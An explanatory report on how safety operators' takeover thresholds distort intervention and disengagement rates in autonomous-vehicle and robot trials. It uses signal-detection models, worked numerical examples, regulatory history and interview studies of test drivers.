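# How safety operators' takeover thresholds distort intervention rates in vehicle and robot trials

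## What safety operators do and what an intervention rate measures

A safety operator, usually called a safety driver in cars, supervises a vehicle or robot under test and can take control of it or stop it. Developers calculate the intervention rate by dividing the number of times operators step in by the miles, hours or tasks covered. The rate depends partly on when operators decide to step in, although engineers, regulators and journalists have for years read it as a measure of how good the machine is. Two operators who watch the same car do the same thing may step in at different moments, or only one may step in, so the rate can change even if the car's behavior does not.

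### Operators and their controls

In a test car or truck, the operator sits in the driver's seat and can end automated driving by braking or steering with the ordinary pedals and wheel. Under the California Department of Motor Vehicles' 2026 rules, the *Order to Adopt*, a test driver must monitor the surroundings, the vehicle and the automated driving system, and be able to take physical control at any time. Every developer in the state starts with a test driver and must cover 50,000 test miles with cars, or 500,000 with heavy trucks, before testing without one, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

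British trials also need an operator, who may be inside the vehicle or outside it. In the November 2023 version of the UK government's *Code of Practice*, this person has to watch both the traffic and the vehicle's systems, and be ready to resume control "even if the system does not issue a takeover demand". (The ministry simplified its safety driver requirements in June 2026, as the update history of the Department for Transport's *Trialling automated vehicle technologies in public* (2019) shows.)

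A delivery robot has no seat, so its operator walks nearby or watches a camera feed from a desk. The British Standards Institution's guide, *Safety operators in automated vehicle testing and trialling*, covers operators who stand outside small vehicles that stay in view. For operators further away, California's road rules distinguish a remote driver, who brakes and steers in real time, from a remote assistant, who gives the vehicle advice or a new goal but does not drive it. The rules apply to motor vehicles on public roads, but the same distinction makes sense for a robot on the pavement. An assistant typically sets waypoints, which are spots on the map for the machine to head for. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, used a waypoint interface for a tracked robot exploring tunnels in simulation, with an emergency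 stop beside the map.

People who supervise robot arms and hands use different controls. In *UniIntervene++* (2026) the operator overrides the arm with a 3D mouse, a knob that moves in every direction, and in *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026) the operator takes over with a pedal. The type of control limits what the log can record. A steering correction or a mouse movement gives some indication of what the operator wanted instead, whereas an emergency stop, the case that *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) examines, shows only whether the operator intervened.

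### Takeovers, disengagements and requests for help

A takeover is the operator's act of taking control or stopping the machine, and this report uses "intervention" to mean the same thing. *Connected and automated vehicles* (Reed, 2022), a vocabulary for the British Standards Institution, similarly defines an intervention as something the safety operator initiates to override automated operation. It uses "handover" only for a transfer of the driving task in either direction between human and system.

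Regulators use the broader term "disengagement." The former California rule, preserved in the California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, applied the term to a switch out of autonomous mode either after a detected failure of the technology or when a test driver took over because safe operation required it. A single disengagement count could therefore combine cases where the software detected a fault and handed over control with cases where the driver took over although the software had detected no fault.

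The shares vary a lot. In *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences*, Song, Chitturi and Noyce (2021) reviewed earlier analyses of the California reports and found disengagements sorted into automated, manual and planned ones (deliberate fault tests). About half were manual in a sample of Waymo reports from 2014 to 2016, while 25% were human-initiated in a later study of several companies. Before 2018 some companies did not clearly separate the types, so readers cannot tell how many of the disengagements in those older totals came from drivers' judgement.

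Roboticists make the same distinction. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to check robot behaviour, calls a system human-gated if a person decides when the human should intervene, and robot-gated if software decides. One robot-gated method in the survey, ThriftyDAgger, requests help when the robot's situation looks unfamiliar or likely to end in failure, but it has a fixed budget of human interventions, so a low intervention count partly reflects that budget. Software can raise false alarms too. In *AutoIntervene* (2026), a monitor hands control of a robot arm to the operator, and the paper reports the share of normal runs with at least one unnecessary transfer.

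Requests of this kind depend on a threshold in the software, and developers can publish it. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) recommends exactly that, because the resulting intervention rate is highly sensitive to where the threshold sits. No comparable setting exists for a human operator. The human equivalent is the takeover threshold, the level of perceived risk at which the operator takes over. If $r(t)$ is the risk an operator perceives at time $t$ and $\theta$ is that operator's threshold, the takeover comes at the first moment when

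$$r(t) \geq \theta.$$

An operator with a high threshold waits longer before taking over. The risk can be something other than a crash. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised simulated robots and stepped in when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress, so their thresholds depended partly on their patience with a slow robot.

The takeover threshold mainly affects takeovers that the human starts. It also has some effect on handovers that the software requests, because a quick operator can take over before the request. If the driver brakes two seconds before the software would have raised an alarm, the log records a manual takeover and no request.

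### From single takeovers to a rate

For cars and trucks, the intervention rate can be written in two ways. Twenty takeovers in 10,000 miles is 2 per 1,000 miles, or 500 miles per intervention. A higher figure looks worse in the first form and better in the second, so it helps to check which form two charts use before comparing them.

Robot-arm studies often measure something else under a similar name. The human intervention rate in *UniIntervene++* counts the steps during which a human had control, so it measures how much of the work the person did. *I3L* (2026), a study of a mobile robot with arms, keeps the two quantities apart. Let $h_t$ be 1 in every frame of the recording in which the human has control and 0 otherwise, let $T$ be the number of frames in the run, and let $M$ be the number of frames that the researchers annotated. The takeover count $K$ and the intervention fraction $F$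 are then

$$K = h_0 + \sum_{t=1}^{T-1}(1-h_{t-1})\,h_t, \qquad F = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}h_t.$$

The product inside the first sum equals 1 only in a frame where human control begins, so $K$ counts takeovers, while $F$ gives the share of time under human control. In a fully annotated run of 1,000 frames, one rescue of 200 frames gives $K=1$ and $F=0.2$, while ten corrections of 20 frames each give $K=10$ and the same $F$. An operator who waits may well produce the first pattern, and one who steps in early the second. A change in threshold can therefore multiply the count by ten without changing the fraction. It can also change the fraction without changing the count, if late rescues take much longer than early corrections.

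### One cyclist, three operators

Suppose a test car travels at 13 metres per second (29 mph) behind a cyclist who rides at 5 metres per second in the same lane. The gap shrinks by 8 metres every second. If the car brakes firmly, at 6 metres per second squared, the gap will shrink by about another 5.3 metres before the car slows to the cyclist's speed. The software has detected the cyclist and will brake when the gap is down to 10 metres. Most people would prefer to brake earlier, but this leaves nearly 5 metres to spare. The dashboard doesn't show the operator that the software has detected the cyclist or when it will brake.

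Operator A presses the brake at a gap of 32 metres, four seconds from contact. The log shows a takeover, but it was unneeded, meaning that the machine would have handled the situation safely. In signal-detection terms, it was a false alarm.

Operator B waits until the gap is 12 metres, a second and a half before contact. The log again shows one takeover. If the software had done nothing, pressing the pedal one second later would have been too late, so anyone reviewing the video would say that B acted just in time.

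Operator C does not intervene. At 10 metres the car brakes by itself and continues behind the cyclist, so C's takeover log stays empty. On a road with a limit of 35 mph or more, the event would still be reported under California's 2026 rules, but as hard braking by the automated system.

So one car and one cyclist have produced two takeovers and one run without a takeover. C's run also shows that B's takeover was, strictly speaking, unneeded, because the car was about to brake. B had no way of knowing this and acted sensibly on what was visible. The log from B's own drive cannot show what the car would have done, because B took over before the car braked. Finding out takes a simulation or another run.

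C's blank log doesn't make C the best operator either. Song and colleagues estimate that test drivers take an average of 0.83 to 0.87 seconds to assume manual control after an alert about a failure. In that time the gap would have shrunk by nearly 7 metres. If the software had failed to brake at 10 metres, C would have had about 3 metres left and needed more than 5. That would have been a missed takeover, meaning one that was necessary but did not happen in time. C logged no interventions partly because the car performed well and partly because C took the risk of relying on it, and both lower the intervention rate.

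Real corrections are often ambiguous in this way. *Q-OIL* scored the human's action and the robot's own action against a reference function that estimates how well each would turn out. The human's action scored higher in 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, so in the rest the robot's action scored at least as well. That remainder is not a false-alarm rate, because the scores compare actions rather than whole takeovers, but it does weaken the assumption that a takeover proves the machine wrong.

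### Who wants the number

Developers want the intervention rate for progress charts because supervised testing already produces the data and the rate usually falls over time, as they hope. *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* plots the share of robot steps under human control over the last five attempts as its main curve, where a falling line represents a robot that needs less help.

Regulators collected intervention data for a decade. California required companies to file yearly disengagement reports, and the California DMV's form (2021) had spaces for each vehicle's total disengagements and its miles in autonomous mode. The US Department of Transportation's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (2024) analysed the reports for 2022 and 2023 to assess the limits of automated driving systems. After an early round of reports, Consumer Watchdog, a Californian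 advocacy group, cited figures such as Delphi's 178 disengagements in 3,125 miles to argue that the cars were not ready to operate without human drivers.

Investors and the press used disengagement figures because companies published little else. Reporters could rank the companies by miles per disengagement. Urmson, who headed the self-driving company Aurora, complained in *The fuzzy numbers for tracking AV progress* that such figures had become "de facto measures of progress". Urmson argued that the count is a poor indicator of performance without context, because very few disengagements can mean that the system is learning nothing from its test routes, while many in similar situations suggest that it is not learning enough.

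California has since dropped the disengagement report. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the old count included precautionary and routine interventions and gave no meaningful insight into safety. In effect, the count reflected drivers' caution as well as the cars' failures.

### The threshold as a confound

The machine creates situations, some dangerous and some only alarming, and the safety operator decides in which ones to take over. A change in either the machine's behavior or the operator's threshold for taking over therefore changes the intervention count.

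Suppose two companies test identical cars on identical roads, but the first employs people like operator A and the second employs people like operator C. Every slow cyclist adds a takeover to the first company's record and none to the second's, so the second car looks much better when ranked by miles per intervention. The difference in operators is a confound, meaning something other than the machine's quality that differs between two tests and changes the measured result. Its effect on the rate depends on how many situations fall between the two operators' thresholds, and is simple to calculate once those situations are quantified.

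A confound can also hide a real difference. If the first company improves its car and tells its drivers to be more careful in the same month, the intervention rate may stay flat despite the improvement. But a threshold that stays the same across both tests does not confound the comparison between them, even if it is unusual. Two cars supervised by operator A will both have high rates, and A's caution alone cannot explain why one is higher.

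Routes and weather also confound intervention rates, and these effects are more familiar. An empty suburb at dawn yields fewer takeovers than a city centre in the rain. The old California reports included the type of road and a description of the conditions, but not how much risk the driver had been willing to accept, so readers cannot correct for it.

A simulator can separate the operator's effect on interventions from the machine's, because it can show different people exactly the same machine behaviour. Jiang and colleagues did this with 27 participants, who all watched the same recorded runs of the tunnel robot up to the point where they chose to help it. They stepped in at different moments, and since the robot behaved identically each time, the differences had to come from the people and how they read the screen. The experiment allowed only one intervention per run, so it could show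 differences in timing but not in counts. On a road, differences in timing can change the count, because a car that gets two more seconds will sometimes solve the problem by itself.

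## How a shift in the threshold changes the measured rate

A shift in the takeover threshold changes the intervention rate more when more situations fall between the old threshold and the new one. To estimate the change, an analyst needs a model of how operators decide to take over and a rough estimate of how many alarming situations turn out to be harmless.

### An operator's idea of safety

*Modeling Supervisor Safe Sets for Improving Collaboration in Human-Robot Teams* (McPherson, Scobee and colleagues, 2018) models a person who watches several robots and steps in to prevent collisions. Its definition of safety comes from control theory. Some states are off limits, such as any position that overlaps an obstacle. A larger region around them, the reachable set, contains every state from which even the best steering cannot guarantee that the robot avoids the obstacle. All other states belong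 to the safe set. A robot one metre from a wall, heading for it at full speed and unable to turn in time, has already left the safe set even though it has not hit anything.

A value function $V(x)$ expresses this as a number. For a robot in state $x$ (its position and heading, say), $V(x)$ is roughly the smallest clearance it will have if it steers as well as possible from now on while any disturbances push it the wrong way. $V$ is positive in the safe set and negative in the reachable set.

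People who supervise robots don't solve these equations. McPherson and colleagues assume that they run a rough mental simulation, using their own idea of how sharply the robot can turn. Each supervisor therefore has an internal value function $V_S$, which may differ from $V$, and a margin $\mu$ that the supervisor wants to keep. The supervisor steps in when

$$V_S(x) \leq \mu + w, \qquad w \sim N(0,\sigma_S^2),$$

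where $w$ is random noise that changes from one judgement to the next. $V_S$ measures safety rather than risk, so this is the earlier rule $r(t) \geq \theta$ with the signs reversed. An operator with a large margin $\mu$ has a low takeover threshold.

Operators step in when their own estimate of $V(x)$ falls to the margin, whatever its true value, even if the robot is still safe and about to turn away by itself. One experienced participant in the tunnel study by Jiang and colleagues suspected afterwards that the robot would have corrected itself if given more time.

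The model also separates two reasons for braking early that look the same in a log: wanting a large margin and underestimating the brakes. In the cyclist example, the gap closed at 8 metres per second and firm braking used up 5.3 metres of it. Suppose two operators both brake at a gap of 12 metres. The first knows how well the car brakes and wants a margin of 6.7 metres. The second thinks the car brakes only half as hard, so expects braking to use up 10.7 metres, and wants a margin of 1.3 metres. If the gap closes at 16 metres per second instead, the first will brake at 28 metres and the second at 44. Telling both operators how well the car brakes would change only the second one's behaviour.

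To estimate the margin, McPherson and colleagues note the states $x_1, \dots, x_p$ at which a person stepped in, calculate the value of each, and take the mean and variance:

$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{j=1}^{p} V_S(x_j), \qquad \hat{\sigma}^2 = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{j=1}^{p}\left(V_S(x_j)-\hat{\mu}\right)^2.$$

Researchers cannot observe $V_S$ directly, so they repeat the calculation for a library of candidate functions, each based on a different operator belief about how sharply the robot turns, and keep the one that makes the observed interventions most likely. This works well in an experiment where every robot heads for an obstacle and every operator eventually has to intervene. It works less well with road logs, because they leave out encounters in which a tolerant operator did not intervene.

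### What the supervisors did

In the experiment, twelve people drove a simulated robot from the keyboard for a minute to get a feel for it, then watched robots drive towards obstacles and chose when to step in. Of the 440 interventions, 397 (90%) were early, with the robot still inside its true safe set. The other 43 came late, after the robot had reached a state from which avoiding the obstacle was no longer guaranteed.

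In the last phase, participants supervised teams of robots that crossed a screen containing ten obstacles. A robot had an 80% chance of detecting an obstacle and steering around it. If it failed, the participant had to remove the obstacle, which carried half the points penalty of a crash. The teams differed in when their robots began to turn. "Standard" robots turned at the last safe moment, "learned" robots turned at the boundary estimated from that participant's earlier interventions, and "conservative" robots steered as if the obstacles were twice as large.

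Unneeded interventions, where all the nearby robots had detected the obstacle, averaged 12.54 per trial with the standard robots, 7.31 with the learned ones and 4.68 with the conservative ones. Both reductions from the standard level were statistically significant, but the difference between the learned and conservative robots was not. Based on the earlier interventions, the model had predicted drops to 55% and 29% of the standard level. The observed figures were 58% and 37%, fairly close for such a simple rule.

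All three teams had the same 20% chance of overlooking an obstacle. The conservative robots had 63% fewer unneeded interventions because they looked less alarming, even though they were no better at detecting obstacles. A car developer could likewise lower an intervention rate by making the car brake earlier for things it already handles.

Three participants had estimated safe sets close to the standard one, three were close to the conservative one, and five preferred gradual, early turns. The researchers excluded anyone whose estimated danger zone failed to cover the true one, and the idealised supervisor in their theory never lets a robot leave the safe set. Both choices suit a study of false alarms, but they leave out operators who are too tolerant and miss real dangers.

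### Hits, misses and false alarms

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty, accounts for misses. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) describe the basic version in *Beyond detection rate*. A signal is either present or absent, and the observer answers "present" if the evidence exceeds a criterion. For a safety operator, the signal is a real danger, the evidence is the highest risk the operator perceives during an encounter, and the criterion is the takeover threshold. A takeover in a dangerous encounter is a hit, a failure to take over in one is a miss, and a takeover in a safe encounter is a false alarm.

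Sensitivity, written $d'$, is the distance between the average perceived risk in harmless encounters and in dangerous ones, in standard deviations. In the simplest version, perceived risk follows a normal curve of the same width in both groups. Sensitivity is then, as *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* explains,

$$d' = z(H) - z(F),$$

where $H$ is the share of dangerous encounters with a takeover, $F$ is the share of harmless ones with a takeover, and $z$ converts a share into the matching point on the standard normal curve. Measured from the average harmless encounter, the threshold is $\theta = -z(F)$. An operator who takes over in 84.1% of dangerous encounters and 6.7% of harmless ones has a sensitivity of $1.0 + 1.5 = 2.5$ and a threshold of 1.5.

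An analyst who knows both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate can tell a change in sensitivity from a change in threshold. The takeover count gives neither rate, because it adds hits to false alarms and doesn't show how many encounters of each kind there were. Skinner and Giesbrecht also warn that the method fails when false alarms are close to zero from the start. False alarms normally fall when the threshold rises and increase when sensitivity declines, but a fall won't show if there are hardly any false alarms. So the two changes are hardest to tell apart in operators who almost never intervene.

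### A worked example: 10,000 miles

The following numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple. A test car drives 10,000 miles and has 1,000 ambiguous encounters, of which 10 would end in a collision if nobody intervened. Perceived risk follows $N(0,1)$ in the 990 harmless encounters and $N(2.5,1)$ in the 10 dangerous ones. With $N_0$ harmless and $N_1$ dangerous encounters, the expected number of takeovers is

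$$K(\theta) = N_0\left[1-\Phi(\theta)\right] + N_1\left[1-\Phi(\theta-d')\right],$$

where $\Phi(\theta)$ is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below $\theta$. The expected number of missed dangers is $N_1\,\Phi(\theta-d')$.

At a threshold of 1.5, the operator takes over in 66.1 harmless encounters and 8.4 dangerous ones, or about 74.5 takeovers in total. That is one every 134 miles. The operator misses 1.6 dangerous encounters.

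If the threshold rises to 2.5 and the car stays the same, the operator takes over in 6.1 harmless encounters and 5 dangerous ones, about 11.1 in all, or one every 897 miles. The rate looks almost seven times better, but the operator now misses 5 dangerous encounters.

If the threshold is again 1.5 and the developer improves the car so that 5 of the 10 dangerous encounters become harmless, the rate rises only from 134 to about 141 miles per takeover. Removing all ten dangers would raise it only to 150. Most of this operator's takeovers are false alarms, and a safer car doesn't reduce those unless it also looks safer to the operator.

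A rising threshold can also hide a decline in the car's safety. If dangerous encounters double from 10 to 20 while the threshold rises from 1.5 to 2.5, the rate still improves from 134 to about 622 miles per takeover, even though missed dangers increase from 1.6 to 10.

### Why the count alone cannot identify the cause

Suppose a company reports that its rate has improved from 134 to 141 miles per takeover. At least three different changes could be responsible:

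| What changed | Takeovers | Miles per takeover | Missed dangers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing (threshold 1.5, sensitivity 2.5, 10 dangers) | 74.5 | 134 | 1.6 |
| The car has 5 dangerous encounters instead of 10 | 70.7 | 141 | 0.8 |
| The threshold rises from 1.5 to 1.53 | 70.7 | 141 | 1.7 |
| Dangerous encounters look milder, so sensitivity falls to 1.5 | 71.1 | 141 | 5.0 |

Shifting the threshold by 0.03 standard deviations has the same effect on the count as halving the number of dangers. It seems unlikely that any operator could hold a threshold that steady for 10,000 miles. Even if one could, random variation would hide the effect of halving the dangers. If takeovers occur independently, a count of about 74 varies by 8 or 9 between identical tests, so detecting a difference this small would take roughly 370,000 miles in each of two tests.

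The loss of sensitivity in the table is the most worrying case. An operator who looks away more often may see dangerous situations as milder than they are, and the company's rate then improves because its operator has become worse at the job. Lower sensitivity can also increase takeovers, which rise to about 314 if harmless situations instead look more alarming by one standard deviation.

Slow reactions can also lower the count. If operator B in the cyclist example had reacted half a second later, the car would have braked first and probably no takeover would have been logged. In a real emergency, the same delay could have caused the operator to miss a necessary takeover.

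Larger improvements can also come from either the car or the operator's threshold. A company could get from 134 to 897 miles per takeover with the same operator if its car had 6.7 times fewer ambiguous encounters of both kinds. The operator would then miss about 0.24 dangers in 10,000 miles, compared with 5 if the threshold had caused the whole improvement. The published rate would be the same in both cases, but the fleet with the changed threshold would have about 21 times as many missed dangers.

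Reviewing the videos and reporting what share of takeovers were necessary helps, but it doesn't reveal the threshold. Researchers who study police searches have the same difficulty, because they know how often officers search drivers and how often they find something, but not how suspicious an officer has to be before searching. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (2016) gives an example in which both rates suggest bias against one group of drivers, although officers search the other group on weaker suspicion. The rates are misleading because officers can tell guilty from innocent drivers more easily in one group.

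Takeovers work the same way. The operator with a threshold of 1.5 produced 66.1 false alarms and 8.4 hits. An operator with a threshold of 2.5 would produce the same counts on a busier route with about 10,650 harmless and 17 dangerous encounters, but would miss 8.4 dangers instead of 1.6. Analysts cannot distinguish these two tests with any statistical adjustment unless they have data on the encounters that the operators let pass.

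Missed takeovers are easier to measure in robot-arm studies because they usually just lead to failed tasks, which can be counted. Partly for this reason, *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* pairs the intervention rate with the success rate. If both rates fall, the robot probably hasn't improved.

### When the threshold matters less

The example depends heavily on the 990 harmless encounters. With only 50 of them and the same 10 dangerous ones, raising the threshold from 1.5 to 2.5 increases the rate from 851 to 1,883 miles per takeover, so it roughly doubles instead of growing almost sevenfold. Halving the number of dangerous encounters at the lower threshold now raises the rate to 1,269 miles, an improvement of about half, which is easy to notice. A robot in a fenced test area with few surprises may be close to this case.

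Rarer dangers, by contrast, make the rate more sensitive to the threshold. If only 1 of the 1,000 encounters is dangerous, the same shift in threshold takes the rate from 148 to 1,492 miles per intervention, a tenfold change. As a car gets safer, its intervention rate therefore depends less on the car and more on the operator, unless the developer also eliminates the alarming but harmless encounters. The threshold may also change as dangers become rarer. *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect* (Song and Wolfe, 2024) reports that people label fewer road clips as hazardous when hazards are rare.

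Very high sensitivity makes the intervention count a decent measure of the machine only if the threshold sits in the gap between harmless and dangerous encounters. At a sensitivity of 6, the two groups barely overlap. Raising the threshold from 3 to 4 moves the rate from 883 to 1,020 miles per intervention, while halving the number of dangerous encounters at a threshold of 3 moves it to about 1,578. But an operator with the same sensitivity who takes over at 1.5 will still produce 66 false alarms out of caution.

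The result also depends on using normal curves, because takeovers come from their tails. Logistic curves have the same general shape and can have the same spread, but they put more encounters at the extremes. With logistic curves, the shift from 1.5 to 2.5 raises the miles per takeover from 143 to 645, a factor of 4.5 instead of 6.7. The direction of the effect is therefore much more reliable than its exact size. The size also depends on the assumed shift of one standard deviation, which is an illustration and not a measurement of any real operator.

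A deeper assumption is that operators react to how risky things look at that moment. *Q-OIL* tested this with its simulated robots and found that the robot's action was about as good, relative to the best available one, just before interventions as at other times. Progress over the preceding steps separated the two much better. People tended to step in after the robot's prospects had stalled or declined for a while, which contradicts models based only on the current state. The researchers replaced these with a rule that makes an intervention likely when

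$$V^*(s_t) - V^*(s_{t-k}) < \delta,$$

where $V^*(s_t)$ estimates the chance of success from the robot's state at step $t$, $k$ is the number of steps the person looks back, and $\delta$ is the least progress the person accepts. This is still a threshold, but a robot that works safely and slowly will cross it more often than one that works fast.

On the road, too, people may judge a machine partly against how they would drive themselves. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, studied 1,887 episodes in which a car with driver assistance was closing on the vehicle ahead. They compared the closing speed, relative to the gap, with what a model of human braking predicted. The more the car exceeded the prediction, the more likely the assistance was to be switched off in the next quarter of a second, even after they accounted for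 how urgent the situation already was. The comparison added only a little predictive power, but the result fits this idea. If drivers do judge this way, a car with safe but unfamiliar habits will be taken over more often.

### How many real takeovers involve danger

In the worked example, only 11% of the cautious operator's takeovers were necessary. Real figures are hard to find. Wang and Zhou's full collection contains 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers on ordinary trips. The drivers were not professional safety operators, so the results may not apply to test fleets, but they give some idea of how often a takeover coincides with measurable danger.

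The researchers screened 5,781 takeovers for signs of danger and reviewed 749 as safety-critical, or about 13%. A takeover qualified if it met any one of nine indicators. Four of these have cut-offs at the 98th percentile, so each selects roughly the most extreme 2% of the cases it covers, however mild those cases are. If every driver had been half as abrupt, these four would have flagged just as many takeovers. The 13% therefore shouldn't be read as the share of takeovers that were necessary.

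Eight of the nine indicators cover only the seconds after the switch to manual driving. Several measure how hard the car brakes or how fast the steering wheel turns, which by then depends largely on the driver. As a result, a driver who slams on the brakes because of a shadow can end up in the safety-critical group, while one who calmly prevents a crash well in advance may not.

The seconds after a takeover are still worth measuring because the danger often continues to grow while the driver responds. A common measure of danger is the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. In 78.5% of 2,031 takeovers in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the takeover than in the five seconds before it.

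Fixed cut-offs give smaller shares. In the same study, 142 of the 3,662 takeovers with usable data (4%) were followed by a time to collision below 2 seconds. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAS-TO*, analysed an earlier version of the collection, with 15,659 takeovers. They counted a takeover as critical if, at the moment it happened, the time to collision was under 3 seconds or the car was less than 0.8 seconds behind the vehicle ahead. The 285 that qualified were 1.8% of all the takeovers, many of which were for planned turns and stops, or 5% of the 5,543 in which the car was closing on a vehicle it could track.

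In those 5,543 cases the median time to collision was 14.9 seconds, while Operator A, the cautious one in the cyclist example, braked at 4 seconds. Most of these drivers acted long before anything was close to going wrong, as the model predicts for people with low thresholds. But many probably preferred to drive that stretch themselves.

The measured danger at the moment of takeover also doesn't show whether the takeover was necessary. Under the 3-second rule, operator B's takeover at 1.5 seconds was critical, although the car was about to brake. Operator A's takeover at 4 seconds was not critical, and would not have been even if the software had failed to detect the cyclist. As Wang and Zhou acknowledge, their recordings cannot show what would have happened if the assistance had stayed on.

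*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) covers 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove in the Phoenix area in 2019 with trained operators on board. For each disengagement, Waymo simulated what its software would have done if the operator had not acted. More than 99.9% of the simulations ended without any contact, and 29 ended in a collision or a minor touch.

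The 99.9% overstates the share of false alarms, because it covers every disengagement and only a tiny fraction of them were related to safety. The result also relies on Waymo's own models of how other road users would have reacted, and it counts a near miss as no contact. But Waymo also published the real contacts, and the sum of these and the 29 simulated ones depends much less on the operator's threshold than the number of disengagements does. A more cautious operator would add thousands of harmless simulations without changing the number of simulated contacts much, and a more tolerant one would turn some of the simulated contacts into real ones, which the sum also includes.

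## Checking what operators were told about when to take over

Managers can change an operator's takeover threshold within hours by asking for earlier or later takeovers. This is the easiest cause of a changed threshold to check, because someone gave the instruction and others heard it. An analyst comparing two intervention rates should find out which takeover rule applied to which operators on which dates. The analyst can start with the written policy, but training, supervisors' comments, appraisals and even a screen on the office wall can also change the threshold without a change in policy.

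### Written rules

Some written rules leave the operator nothing to judge. *Defining Progress in 2020* (Urmson, 2020) divides the disengagements that Aurora learned from into two main types. In a policy disengagement, the operator takes over whenever the car reaches a kind of situation that it can't handle yet, even if the road is calm. In a reactionary disengagement, the operator takes over because something unsafe might happen or because they dislike how the car is driving. A typical reason would be a badly timed lane change. Aurora's operators used to take over before every unprotected left turn (a turn across oncoming traffic without a green arrow). Aurora dropped that rule once it considered the software able to make the turns safely and smoothly.

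The takeover threshold affects only reactionary takeovers. When a policy requires a takeover, operators take over regardless of how risky the situation seems to them. When a company drops the policy, each operator decides whether to take over in those situations based on their own threshold.

To illustrate the effect on the count with invented numbers, suppose the car in the earlier worked example, whose operator has a threshold of 1.5, also meets 200 unprotected left turns in its 10,000 miles. While the rule applies, the operator takes over before all 200. After the company drops the rule, the operator lets the car try every turn and takes over on 20.

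| | Rule in force | Rule retired |
|---|---:|---:|
| Policy takeovers | 200 | 0 |
| Reactionary takeovers | 74.5 | 94.5 |
| Miles per takeover, both types | 36 | 106 |
| Miles per reactionary takeover | 134 | 106 |

The overall rate looks almost three times better and the reactionary rate a fifth worse, although the software and operator are the same in both columns. A company could truthfully publish either figure.

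Urmson counts retired policies as progress, which is reasonable if the car has learned the manoeuvre. But the software probably improved over several months, while the takeover count fell on the day the policy was retired. A company in a hurry could retire the policy too early and get the same fall. For a fair comparison, the analyst can exclude left turns from both periods and report takeovers per left turn separately. Without left turns, both periods have 134 miles per takeover. This method requires a dated list of the policies and the number of times each one applied. Aurora would have needed to update the list regularly, since Urmson described the company as "constantly retiring or refining" its policies. A refinement, such as limiting a policy to left turns after dark, is easier to overlook than a retirement but changes the count in the same way.

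Policies for everything else tend to be vaguer. Operator A, who braked four seconds before reaching the cyclist, and operator C, who never braked, could both have been following an instruction to take over "when necessary for safety". The way people usually interpret such an instruction can also change over the years, even if the wording stays the same.

There may also be no document to check. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, US crash investigators found that the company's self-driving group had no formal safety plan, standard operating procedure or guiding document for safety (techyes, 2019). Uber's operators presumably still had some idea of when to step in, picked up from trainers and colleagues. Investigators can reconstruct such guidance after a serious crash. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Operations Factors Factual Report* reviews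 Uber's hiring practices, training procedures and the operator's duties in the car. Most trials never produce a record like that, so an analyst has to ask the operators.

### What supervisors ask for

Chu, Zong and colleagues (2023) interviewed 26 safety drivers from eight Chinese companies for *Work with AI and Work for AI*. The interviews took place remotely between March and July 2022 and lasted about an hour each. All the drivers had worked with highly automated cars, and 11 had worked for more than one company. Two or three researchers coded each transcript and then grouped the codes into themes.

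Drivers described opposite instructions. One said the company wanted its drivers "to be less sensitive to takeovers", because a driver who steps in at the first odd movement never finds out what the car would have done. Another said a manager insisted on a prompt takeover whenever something felt wrong, and warned that testing the car's limits put company property and the driver's safety at risk. Chu and colleagues found that companies tended to ask for later takeovers if they prioritized efficient testing and good takeover data, and for earlier ones if they prioritized safety.

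With the same car, a company that tells drivers to wait longer before taking over would report more miles per takeover, but we can't tell from the interviews how many more. The researchers collected no takeover logs, did not count how many companies gave each instruction, and withheld the companies' names, so nobody can match an instruction to a published rate. They also recruited partly through personal contacts and acknowledged that drivers may have held back criticism because their work is sensitive. Still, drivers are unlikely to have invented instructions that differ this much, so the study is good evidence that "takeover" means different things at different companies.

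Drivers mostly followed these instructions in calm situations. In emergencies they relied on instinct, and one said there was no time to think about the company's requirements. Twenty-one of the 26 drivers preferred to take control in a risky situation even if the car's decision might be right. One of them expected to keep doing this even after being wrong many times.

A simple way to put this into the threshold model is to give each operator two thresholds, one from the company's rule and one from instinct, and to assume that the operator acts at whichever comes first:

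$$\theta_{\text{effective}} = \min(\theta_{\text{rule}},\ \theta_{\text{instinct}}).$$

A company can then lower the effective threshold as far as it likes to get earlier takeovers, but can raise it only to the point where its drivers get frightened. Suppose drivers instinctively take over at 2.5 and the company asks them to wait until 3.5. In the worked example, a driver who follows instinct will still average 897 miles per takeover and miss 5 of the 10 dangers. A driver who manages to wait will average about 5,500 miles and miss 8.4. Both figures therefore depend heavily on whether drivers can learn to ignore their instinct.

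Tesla's test drivers apparently worked under different rules depending on their team. Braga (2024), in *Being a Tesla Self-Driving Tester Sounds Like the Most Stressful Job Ever*, summarised a Business Insider investigation of a group of these drivers known as Project Rodeo. Business Insider had interviewed nine current and former drivers from the group and three engineers who worked on Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance system. The "golden manual" team followed the rules of the road and used no driver assistance. The "critical intervention" team let the software handle the whole drive and stepped in only to prevent a collision.

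Supervisors enforced the rule to take over late. When drivers took over because a situation had become uncomfortable, supervisors told them they had acted too soon. John Bernal, a former test driver and data analyst, described training in which drivers waited until the wheels touched the white line before braking hard. Another former driver slammed on the brakes when the car was within three feet of a cyclist, who jumped off the bike in terror, and the trainer called the late reaction "perfect".

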